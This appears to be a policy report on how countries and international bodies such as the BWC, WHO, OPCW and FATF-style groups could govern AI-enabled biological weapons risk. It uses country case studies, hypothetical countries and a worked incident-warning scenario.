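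Between May 2023 and March 2024, UNODA held two-day workshops for national contact points in regions including Africa, Latin America and Central Asia, according to its *Summary Report Training Course for BWC National Contact Points*. Two days is enough time to explain the treaty and introduce officials to their counterparts, but not to teach them how to judge a biological AI tool. Scientists need training too. A 2025 report summarised in UNIDIR's *Chemical and biological weapons* found that their education often neglects how others could misuse their research.

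Checking results is the weakest step. Countries can invite others to examine how they carry out the BWC, by reviewing documents or visiting laboratories, but UNIDIR counted only six of these peer reviews between 2013 and August 2024. The annual BWC declarations could also reveal gaps, but RSIS's *Advancing BWC Confidence Building Measures in Southeast Asia* (2025) reports that most states parties do not make full use of other countries' declarations.

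RSIS, a research school in Singapore, looks at how the trust-building arrangements of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could help. A regional group is a sensible place to start because its members often share borders, diseases and suppliers. ASEAN members could, for example, form a small team of reviewers to visit one member each year. Not every member could afford its own AI specialist, but the team would need only one or two.

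### What the existing guidance leaves to countries

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in 2022, is the broadest guidance. According to WHO, countries will need to adapt it to their own needs. It covers accidents, deliberate misuse and dual-use research (peaceful research that someone could also use to cause harm). It includes nine values and principles, a six-step approach to putting them into practice, and checklists for groups such as governments, research institutions and publishers.

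The framework leaves the most difficult decisions to national authorities, such as when a project is too dangerous to fund or publish. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits. Two countries could therefore follow the framework carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same biological AI tool. In February 2026 WHO offered an online course and case studies, but its tool for evaluating how well countries manage these risks was still "forthcoming".

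WHO's 2024 laboratory biosecurity guidance is more practical. It is meant to help countries, particularly those that lack regulations, control high-consequence pathogens. The Microbiologist reported that it emphasises a biosafety committee in each organisation, with national oversight, and advises on keeping laboratories secure during wars and natural disasters. Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* adds that the guidance gives recommendations for individual laboratories, institutions and countries.

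A committee that already approves experiments with dangerous viruses could also review plans to publish an AI model trained on the results. But a committee can only review work done in its own institution, so guidance that relies on such committees does not work well for an AI company with no laboratory.

The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations and private groups, deals with AI more directly. The *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, from its biosafety and biosecurity group, supports the WHO framework and calls on countries to write standard guidance on how, where and under what conditions laboratories may synthesise pathogens or parts of them. It also supports safeguards built into AI models and stronger controls where digital designs become physical material.

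The statement does not say which models need safeguards or who should check them. It also dated quickly, because the group praised a 2023 US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A country that had copied the order would have had to decide whether to keep a policy the United States had abandoned. Governments are safer adopting a technical standard with its own revision process than another government's current policy.

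### How a code of conduct became a dispute

The Tianjin guidelines, which scientists completed in 2021, are a model for universities and professional bodies that want to write their own codes of conduct. They draw on earlier ethical guidelines for chemists. WHO lists their ten elements, which include obeying the law, managing the research process, training, responsible publication and the role of institutions. A university could apply the publication element to AI by asking researchers to consider misuse before releasing a model's weights. The guidelines leave each country or institution to decide who checks compliance and what happens to people who ignore them.

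The guidelines give mild advice and have had support from both American and Chinese institutions. Johns Hopkins University helped develop them, and the Global Health Security Agenda's group endorsed them. Even so, governments argued over them on 17 August 2026, when the BWC Working Group discussed a sentence in its draft report that would "acknowledge" them.

The United States proposed deleting the sentence. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note", which is weaker because it implies no approval. Russia also disagreed with the American position. CBW Events does not record why the United States wanted the deletion, or whether delegates settled the question later that week.

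The disagreement was probably more about giving China diplomatic credit than about the ten elements, though it may also have been about singling out one code. Either way, losing the sentence would do limited practical harm. The 2025 draft already encouraged countries to develop codes of conduct in general, according to CBW Events, and any university can adopt the Tianjin text without approval under the BWC. The loss would mainly affect officials who want to cite an agreed international document when a university asks why it needs a code.

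A government that wants to avoid the dispute can put the same ideas into a code with a local name. This would probably work better in any case, because scientists are more likely to follow a code their own academy helped write.

### What happened in four countries

Governments start adapting international guidance in very different ways, as Kenya, Uganda, Mexico and South Korea show. UNODA describes three of the cases, and WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024) covers Uganda's trial of the framework.

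| Country | Starting point | What changed | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The foreign ministry handled the BWC | In 2009 the national science council took over and set up a committee | Not given | Annual declarations since 2010; a bill drafted in 2010 and reviewed in 2020 |
| Uganda | No clear policy on dual-use research | A one-year trial from August 2023, led by the prime minister's office | Canada helped pay; no total given in the summary | An information paper and a road map for adopting the framework |
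| Mexico | Several ministries shared duties under arms treaties | A high-level committee in 2007 to coordinate them and propose laws | Not given | One body that links Mexico to treaty organisations |
| South Korea | A chemical weapons law from 2006, with biological rules in several other acts | A revised law covering both kinds of weapon | Not given | One set of prohibitions and controls under the trade and industry ministry |

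Kenya moved responsibility because it wanted scientists involved. The change seems to have helped with work the council could do itself, such as collecting information for the yearly declaration. It did not produce a law, which needed support from ministers and parliament. Mexico's committee, by contrast, includes the foreign, defence and finance ministries, but UNODA's list of members does not include health, agriculture or science. The committee can propose a law but might struggle to judge what an AI tool can do.

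Uganda's trial combined political authority with technical knowledge. The prime minister's office coordinated it, and the people who wrote it up came from universities, laboratories, agricultural research and local government. They surveyed research organisations, held workshops for officials and specialists, and then sought support from senior decision-makers. This order was sensible because they could then tell ministers about specific gaps rather than a general threat.

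But Uganda's trial mainly produced documents, meetings and greater awareness. These are evidence that the country prepared well, but not yet that its research is safer. WHO's representative in Uganda called the trial "a critical first step" and wrote that much remained to be done. Because Canada supported the work, it is also unclear whether Uganda can continue it on its own budget.

South Korea made the clearest legal change, helped by an existing law it could build on. Chile did something similar in 2020, when it passed one law covering both the chemical and biological weapons treaties. A combined law saves parliamentary time, but the two kinds of weapon need different checks. Inspectors can weigh a stock of chemicals, but weighing a stock of bacteria is less useful because bacteria multiply. The Korean act controls the manufacture and trade of specific biological agents, so a newly designed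 virus might fall under its general ban but not its licensing rules.

None of the four cases tests a national rule for AI developers, and the Kenyan, Mexican and Korean changes came before ChatGPT's release. The cases are better evidence about how governments organise themselves than about which AI safeguards work. The lack of cost figures is also a problem, because a finance minister will ask about costs first.

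### Three invented countries

Suppose there are three countries called Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has a company that builds one of the most capable AI models. Birch has 12 DNA suppliers but no such company. Cedar imports its AI and DNA, and has five laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens.

All three should begin with the same two measures, though their next steps differ. The justice ministry drafts a law that makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological weapon, to attempt to do so, or to help someone else do so, whether or not AI is involved. Meanwhile, the government names a contact who can receive an urgent warning from abroad at any hour.

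| Order | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Require biological testing of the most capable models before release (AI institute, with the health ministry) | Make synthesis screening a condition of each supplier's licence (health products regulator) | Secure the five laboratories and keep an inventory of their pathogens (health and agriculture ministries) |
| Fourth | Require managed access for models above a set level of danger (technology ministry) | Send suppliers secret test orders and act on failures (national standards body) | Let laboratories buy DNA only from suppliers that pass recognised tests (science council) |
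| Fifth | Apply Cedar's purchasing rule to its own laboratories (research funder) | Require licences to export benchtop synthesisers (trade ministry) | Register benchtop synthesisers and vouch for researchers who seek access to foreign models (science council) |
| Work it can leave to others | Testing Birch's suppliers | Testing Alder's models | Both |

Alder probably needs a new law for its third measure, because the company may not need a licence or public money. Alder could also follow INHR's suggestion to assess the risks of a biological AI tool before anyone develops it, not just before its release. Birch can act faster if its suppliers already hold licences. Cedar can use a purchasing rule because the state pays for most of its laboratories. It does not need an AI testing institute, because a few trained officials could read the test results from Alder and decide what they mean for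 Cedar.

Suppose a man in Cedar downloads an open-weight model, uses it to plan an attack and orders a dangerous sequence from Birch. Alder cannot take the model back. The supplier in Birch flags the order, finds that the man has no laboratory, refuses the order and tells the regulator. Birch's contact calls Cedar's contact that afternoon, and Cedar's police can investigate because an attempt is already a crime there.

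If Birch had no screening rule, the DNA might arrive. If Cedar had no named contact, the warning could sit in an embassy's inbox, and if it had not made attempts a crime, its police might have to wait until the man had made something. Cedar's cheapest measures are therefore as important as Birch's technical ones. Testing in Alder could have led the developer not to publish the next, more capable model, though it would not have stopped this man.

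### How adaptation can go wrong

A government under pressure from industry may dilute a screening rule by adding words such as "where practicable" or by exempting small suppliers. Even where such changes seem reasonable for a poor country, it is better to give suppliers more time to comply. Birch, for example, could give a small supplier two years and free software to meet the standard without lowering the pass mark. The extension needs a fixed end date so that it does not become an exemption.

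A country that copies another country's law may be unable to enforce it. Suppose Cedar copied Alder's law, which requires a yearly inspection of every biological laboratory. Cedar has 200 of them, including school and hospital laboratories, and two inspectors who can each make 30 visits a year, so the average laboratory would be inspected about once every three years. A law that focused on the five laboratories with dangerous pathogens would protect Cedar better, because inspectors could visit each of those every three months and still have 40 visits a year left for the others.

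The Public Health Agency of Canada has designed a method for countries that want to avoid copying a foreign model law. UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the method as modular, so officials can work through the parts they need at their own pace. CBW Events cites competition for parliamentary time and a lack of money for enforcement as common reasons for weak implementation. A foreign model law may help with drafting, but it doesn't free up parliamentary time or fund enforcement.

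A supplier could move from Birch to a country that does not require screening. Suppose this would save it 2% of its revenue, but 60% of its sales go to countries with a purchasing rule like Cedar's. An honest business would stay and screen rather than risk those sales. Importing countries can therefore influence suppliers they have no power to regulate, though a supplier has less reason to stay if most of its customers are in countries without such a rule.

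This works less well for AI, because developers of free biological AI tools have no sales to lose. If Alder restricts such tools, developers can release them from another country, and users in Alder can still download the files. Research funders and journals have more influence, since academic developers need grants and want to publish papers.

### What has to be the same everywhere

A rule needs to be the same in every country when a weak version in one would put people in others at risk, or when officials in different countries have to understand each other's results. Countries can adapt most other details.

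| Subject | Should be the same | Can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The ban covers any agent without a peaceful purpose, including new ones | Sentences, courts and which act contains the ban |
| DNA screening | Which sequences suppliers must flag, and the pass mark in tests | Whether the duty comes from a law, a licence or a funding rule |
| AI testing | How testers describe their methods and results | Which institute runs the tests, or whose results a country uses |
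| Warnings | What a report contains and how quickly it must go out | Which agency receives it |
| Laboratories | Someone can account for every dangerous pathogen | Locks, staffing, training and inspection schedules |

The definition in the first row is easy to get wrong. UNODA warns that definitions in national law must not change the scope of the treaty's ban. If a parliament defined a biological weapon by listing 60 known pathogens, a virus designed with AI might be legal until officials updated the list. Lists are useful for export licences and laboratory permits, but the crime should be defined by purpose.

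One objection is that uniform rules mostly reflect the countries that write them. A screening test written by American and European experts may needlessly delay a laboratory in Cedar that works with a local virus every week. This is a good reason to keep the uniform list short and let countries such as Cedar help write it, but a weaker reason to let each country set its own pass mark, because a malicious buyer could look for the lowest one.

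Open-weight models are the hardest case. People in every country can use them, so the argument for a common release rule is at least as strong as for DNA. But governments disagree about how dangerous the models are and how much a rule would hurt their own researchers and companies, and they have no equivalent of ISO 20688-2 to adopt. Until they have one, a country like Cedar has to plan for models that neither it nor Alder can withdraw, which makes Cedar's DNA purchasing rule and laboratory security more urgent.

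## Which forum should do which task?

Existing bodies should divide the work, and a small group of willing governments should move first on DNA screening and on warnings about dangerous models. The BWC should continue to define what is banned, because it has the legal authority and nearly every country belongs to it. A new agency could be useful one day, but its founders would have to persuade the same governments that have spent four years negotiating two committees and a fund.

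A serious drawback of dividing the work is that nobody is in charge of the whole problem. This matters most when testers find a dangerous model before anyone has misused it, because no international body has the job of dealing with that warning.

### Leaving it to the BWC, or to the Geneva Protocol

The best argument for letting the BWC lead is that its decisions rest on a legal ban that covers armies as well as terrorists. Its main weakness is the institution behind the ban. SIPRI observes that the treaty's 50th anniversary in 2025 reaffirmed how strong the norm against biological weapons is, but also how hard governments find it to build a working institution around it. The Trench's *Biological weapons* predicts that they will keep building separate mechanisms one at a time, most likely until after the 2032 Review Conference. That is too slow for a government worried about an AI model released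 this year.

If the December talks fail, some individual delegates would rather turn to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans only the use of biological weapons. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) points out that the Protocol's scope would cover investigations of alleged use and scientific advice to support them. Negotiators would also avoid the argument over Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention.

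The 1925 Geneva Protocol would be a poor substitute for the BWC on AI. It had 146 parties in April 2025, over 40 fewer than the BWC, and is barely a page long. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it belongs to the laws of war and did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling weapons. Experts working under it could ask whether an army had used AI to design a virus it released, but they would struggle to justify studying a model that might help a terrorist make one.

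The protocol also has no secretariat or regular meetings. Russia, Iran and the United States are all parties to it, so the governments that disagree in the Working Group would meet again in the new forum. Its members could still take on the narrow job of keeping a list of AI and genomics specialists who can help UN investigators after an alleged attack.

### Letting a small group move first

Any group of governments can agree on a rule, apply it at home and give other countries a reason to adopt it. The group can act quickly because it doesn't need consent from governments that object.

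Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) designed a version of this for civilian AI. An international body would certify countries, not individual companies, if their national rules met a minimum standard. Members could refuse to export specialised AI hardware to countries without a certificate. The design borrows from international bodies that regulate civil aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) similarly recommended that the United States start G7 talks about an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

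The main weakness is that countries outside the group are affected by a rule they did not write. Given the arguments over Article X, many would suspect that rich countries had invented a new reason to refuse them equipment. The group could reduce this problem by offering training and free testing along with the rule, and by inviting a few importing countries to help draft it.

### Founding a new agency

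At the UN in September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety. It would be based on the BWC but answer to the Security Council. Kazakhstan promised a gradual approach in its *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021). By November 2024, it had drafted a 24-article statute and changed "Safety" in the name to "Security", which tied the agency more closely to weapons.

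That month a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution encouraging BWC members to consider the idea. According to The Trench, the EU thought it too early to endorse one solution. The United States wanted a self-governing body with a different role from the health organisations, and Singapore wanted one that could investigate violations without outside interference. Kazakhstan is still pursuing the idea and discussed the agency with Russia in May 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026).

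A second proposal went to the G20 in 2022. In *Establishing a Multilateral Biodefense & Biosecurity Network*, Kembuan, Sunjaya and Wang asked the G20 to found an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its 11 tasks would include auditing countries' biosecurity, coordinating the accreditation of laboratories, reviewing readiness every five years and helping to distribute vaccines. Members would share a budget and could divert some of their defence spending to it. The proposal gives no cost, does not explain how auditors would get into a military laboratory, and does not mention AI.

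The strongest case for an agency of this kind is that it could both help countries and inspect them. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, so countries that want its help have a reason to accept its inspectors. A biological agency could offer the same exchange, and its permanent staff could respond to a warning at any time of year.

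However, nuclear material is much easier to track than bacteria or AI models. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) concluded that the nuclear approach "would not work at all well for AI". An analysis in Lawfare looked at how the IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, handled difficult cases such as Iran. It found that such institutions are important but have limits that anyone copying them should consider.

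Founding an agency would also take a long time. Negotiators finished the chemical weapons treaty in September 1992, but it entered into force and the OPCW opened only in April 1997. BWC members would have to start again, because the organisation they once planned was part of the draft protocol that failed in 2001.

The Trench suggests a more modest use for Kazakhstan's idea. Kazakhstan could invite researchers to design parts of a future organisation and circulate their work as technical reports, as Canada did during the chemical weapons talks. Governments could study the reports without taking a political position on them. This would be a better use of Kazakhstan's effort than adding detail to a statute that others are not ready to negotiate.

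### Dividing the work among existing bodies

This design could start working soon because the bodies already have staff, members and some money. Its weakness is that tasks outside every body's remit could be neglected. The German Marshall Fund's article on biosecurity diplomacy warns that institutions with different aims have developed separately, and that this may increasingly hinder cooperation as AI and biotechnology advance.

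The same problem exists inside single governments. FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* describes how US export control officials cannot act on a danger that export rules do not cover, while the officials who implement the BWC focus on states and on the intention to make weapons. When the White House recognises a new problem, no single agency has the authority to solve it. Governments that choose this design therefore need to name one lead body for each task. The history of three earlier arrangements gives some idea of which tasks suit which kind of body.

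### Why the chemical weapons treaty has a science board

The chemical weapons treaty has had a Scientific Advisory Board since 1998. France proposed one in 1987, and negotiators wrote it into the treaty in deliberately vague terms that everyone could accept. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* reports that governments then spent the four years before the treaty took effect failing to agree on how the board would work. Once in force, the treaty required a board, so members had to settle the question, which took about seven months. Iran, Pakistan and Russia, all important in the earlier talks, had not ratified the treaty in time for the first conference.

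The BWC does not mention a science board, so its members have no obligation to create one. A government that dislikes the proposed science mechanism can keep negotiating rather than agree to it.

The board's work on AI shows what the BWC lacks. The OPCW's Director-General announced a temporary group on AI in July 2024. Its 15 members, from 14 countries, worked throughout 2025 and met in The Hague and Shanghai. The EU and the United States paid for the group, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), makes 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs of AI misuse, contact companies whose chemical design tools anyone can use without checks, and pair countries that have advanced AI with countries still developing it.

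The group took 20 months from announcement to report, which is not fast, but the Director-General could start it without every government's agreement. He also answers the board's advice in comments to the Executive Council, a smaller group of member governments, as a 2025 OPCW document shows. The BWC has no official with these powers. It is too early to know how many of the 16 recommendations the OPCW will carry out.

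### How the Financial Action Task Force's standards spread

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created FATF in 1989. A year later it published 40 voluntary and rather vague recommendations against money laundering. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* now counts 205 jurisdictions that have committed to them, most through nine regional bodies. Members review one another's laws and practice and publish the results.

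FATF's standards spread partly because banks care which countries are on its list of poor performers. A bank that deals with a listed country may face extra checks and risks, so it has a reason to move its business elsewhere. This gives governments a financial reason to improve.

FATF's record is less impressive than it first appears. According to FATF's own figures, cited in Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the state of effectiveness and compliance with the FATF standards* (2022), only 36% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations in 2012, more than 20 years after the recommendations appeared. The share reached 76% by 2022, but many countries still had trouble prosecuting major cross-border cases or stopping criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies.

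How much the lists achieved is also unclear. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report that the first blacklist had mixed results, and that members suspended it after strong criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* points out that banks may react while a review is under way, which makes the effect of the listing itself hard to measure.

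FATF is a good model for synthesis screening, because importing countries can take business away from suppliers that fail a test. It is less suited to open-weight AI models, which people can download for free. The Responsible AI Institute's *FATF is a model for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* supports the comparison in general but accepts that FATF's enforcement methods do not transfer easily to AI. The gap between laws and results under FATF could also arise in biosecurity, so a screening group should send suppliers test orders from the beginning, not just read their countries' laws.

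### What outlasted the Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Leaders met four times, and each country announced what it would do at home. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". This worked because no leader wanted to arrive with nothing to announce, and they all knew the others would ask about old pledges at the next summit. Ukraine, for instance, sent away the last of its highly enriched uranium shortly before the 2012 summit.

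Russia stayed away from the fourth nuclear security summit in 2016, and there was no fifth. Countries no longer had a next summit as a deadline, but some of the results lasted. The uranium that Ukraine had given up was not returned. In 2014, 35 countries had also promised to apply the IAEA's security recommendations at home, and the agency circulated the promise as an official document that other countries could join. China and India later did.

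The AI summits and the Paris Call also rely on voluntary pledges and could lose momentum just as easily. Governments could protect a biosecurity pledge by passing a law, funding a testing programme several years in advance, or asking a permanent organisation to keep the text and collect yearly reports on it.

### Do governments keep their summit promises?

The best-known figures on G7 compliance come from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. Its director, Kirton, reports that members' compliance with the AI and quantum computing promises they made in 2018 and 2025 averages 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the AI, quantum and digital promises made at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, compliance averaged 91%, with the United States at 84%.

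The researchers choose a set of promises from each summit and search for evidence of what each member did about them. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

A government that fully keeps half of its promises and partly keeps the other half has an average of +0.5, which converts to 75%. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that members fully kept 74 promises out of 100.

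The scores also measure only whether a government acted, not whether the action worked, and a government gets credit for things it would have done without the summit. Vague promises are easier to keep, so when the G7's non-proliferation directors promised "expert-level work" on biosecurity in 2025, a single meeting might have earned them partial credit. None of Kirton's figures is specifically about biological risk. The scores are still reasonable evidence that G7 members usually do something after a summit, and a good reason to write promises with a number and a date.

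### Five tasks and who should lead them

| Task | Best lead | Mandate and members | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting norms | BWC | Legal ban; nearly 190 countries | Strong on treaty law, weak on AI | Years |
| Scientific assessment | UN panel on AI now; BWC science mechanism later | The panel covers only non-military uses | Strong on AI | Yearly reports and short briefs |
| Technical standards | ISO for DNA screening; network of AI institutes for model tests | Voluntary; China belongs to ISO but was not a founder of the network | Strong | Months for a test, years for a formal standard |
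| Funding | Global Partnership for security; Pandemic Fund for detection | Clear for both, though neither was set up for AI | Strong on projects | Often a year or more |
| Response to an incident | WHO once people are ill; nobody before that | WHO covers outbreaks in nearly every country | Strong on disease | Hours or days for an outbreak |

**Norms** can come from a slow body because they should last for decades. A statement confirming that the BWC's ban covers AI-designed agents would be as useful in 2040 as in 2027. If one government blocked it there, the UN General Assembly could adopt a similar, non-binding statement by majority vote.

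Scientific assessment is needed sooner. While the science mechanism is still under negotiation, governments could ask the UN panel for a short brief on how terrorists or careless laboratories might misuse AI. They could also ask the OPCW's board to examine AI-designed toxins, since the chemical weapons treaty also covers toxins. Neither body could properly study AI-designed viruses in a military programme, which is the strongest scientific reason for the BWC to have its own experts.

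Technical standards involve a choice between authority and speed. NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) noted that the UN's civil aviation agency takes more than two years to develop a standard. A foundation such as IBBIS can revise its list of dangerous sequences much faster but cannot make anyone use it. ISO should therefore set the general rule, specialists should update the test orders, and national regulators should decide the pass mark.

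The two existing funding bodies, the Pandemic Fund and the Global Partnership, need only a clear division of work. The Pandemic Fund should fund projects that help countries detect any outbreak, and the Global Partnership should fund projects that train officials to stop deliberate misuse. The two could publish a joint page so applicants know where to apply.

The present system is weakest at incident response. WHO's rules require a country to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. After an attack, a country can ask for help under Article VII of the BWC. Both arrangements apply only once an incident has happened. GCSP's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) traces governments' efforts to make Article VII work in practice.

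### One warning, followed through the system

Suppose that in March 2027, Singapore's AI institute finds that a popular model can guide a beginner through the steps at which beginners usually fail when making a known pathogen. The American company that makes the model runs the main version on its own servers and has also published a smaller version that gives the same help. There is no sign that anyone has misused either version.

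The institute calls the company, which blocks the answers on its servers that evening but cannot change the copies people have downloaded. The institute then tells its government, where officials from the digital, health and foreign ministries spend Tuesday deciding who should warn other countries.

On Wednesday the institute contacts its partners in the network. They could repeat the test, but the network exists to compare methods, not to issue alerts. A full description of the test would also contain the dangerous answers, and nobody has agreed on a safe way to send it.

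Singapore's diplomats turn to the international bodies for help on Thursday. The BWC's support unit can pass on a letter, but its four staff cannot assess an AI model, and no government has broken the treaty. WHO has no outbreak to investigate. The alert channel between Washington and Beijing might be the quickest way to reach China, but Singapore is not part of it and would have to persuade the Americans to use it.

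By Friday, nobody has told the DNA suppliers which pathogen is involved, so they cannot watch for orders related to it. They have the best chance of stopping a person who is using a downloaded copy, but no international body is responsible for informing them.

Clearer thresholds would help, but they are difficult to write. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten real and constructed cases, including chemical and biological ones. They found design patterns that cause such criteria to miss incidents systematically, and concluded that the criteria depend on supporting infrastructure, beginning with agreed definitions. A rule that counted victims, for example, would score Singapore's warning as zero. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* argues that escalation must come early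 enough for other countries to contain the problem, which in this case means before anyone is hurt.

The network of AI institutes is best placed to handle these warnings because its members can check whether they are true. One institute could serve as the duty office for six months at a time. It would ask a second institute to repeat the test within two days, then privately notify the developer, health agencies, DNA suppliers and a named contact in each government, including China's. Only the institutes would see the model's dangerous answers.

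Companies may object that a mistaken warning could damage them, and the second test is meant to reduce that risk. A harder problem is that several institutes employ few biologists, so the duty office would need specialists on call from a health agency. The members could check how well the arrangement works by running a drill with a harmless invented case and timing how long the message takes to reach a DNA supplier in another country.
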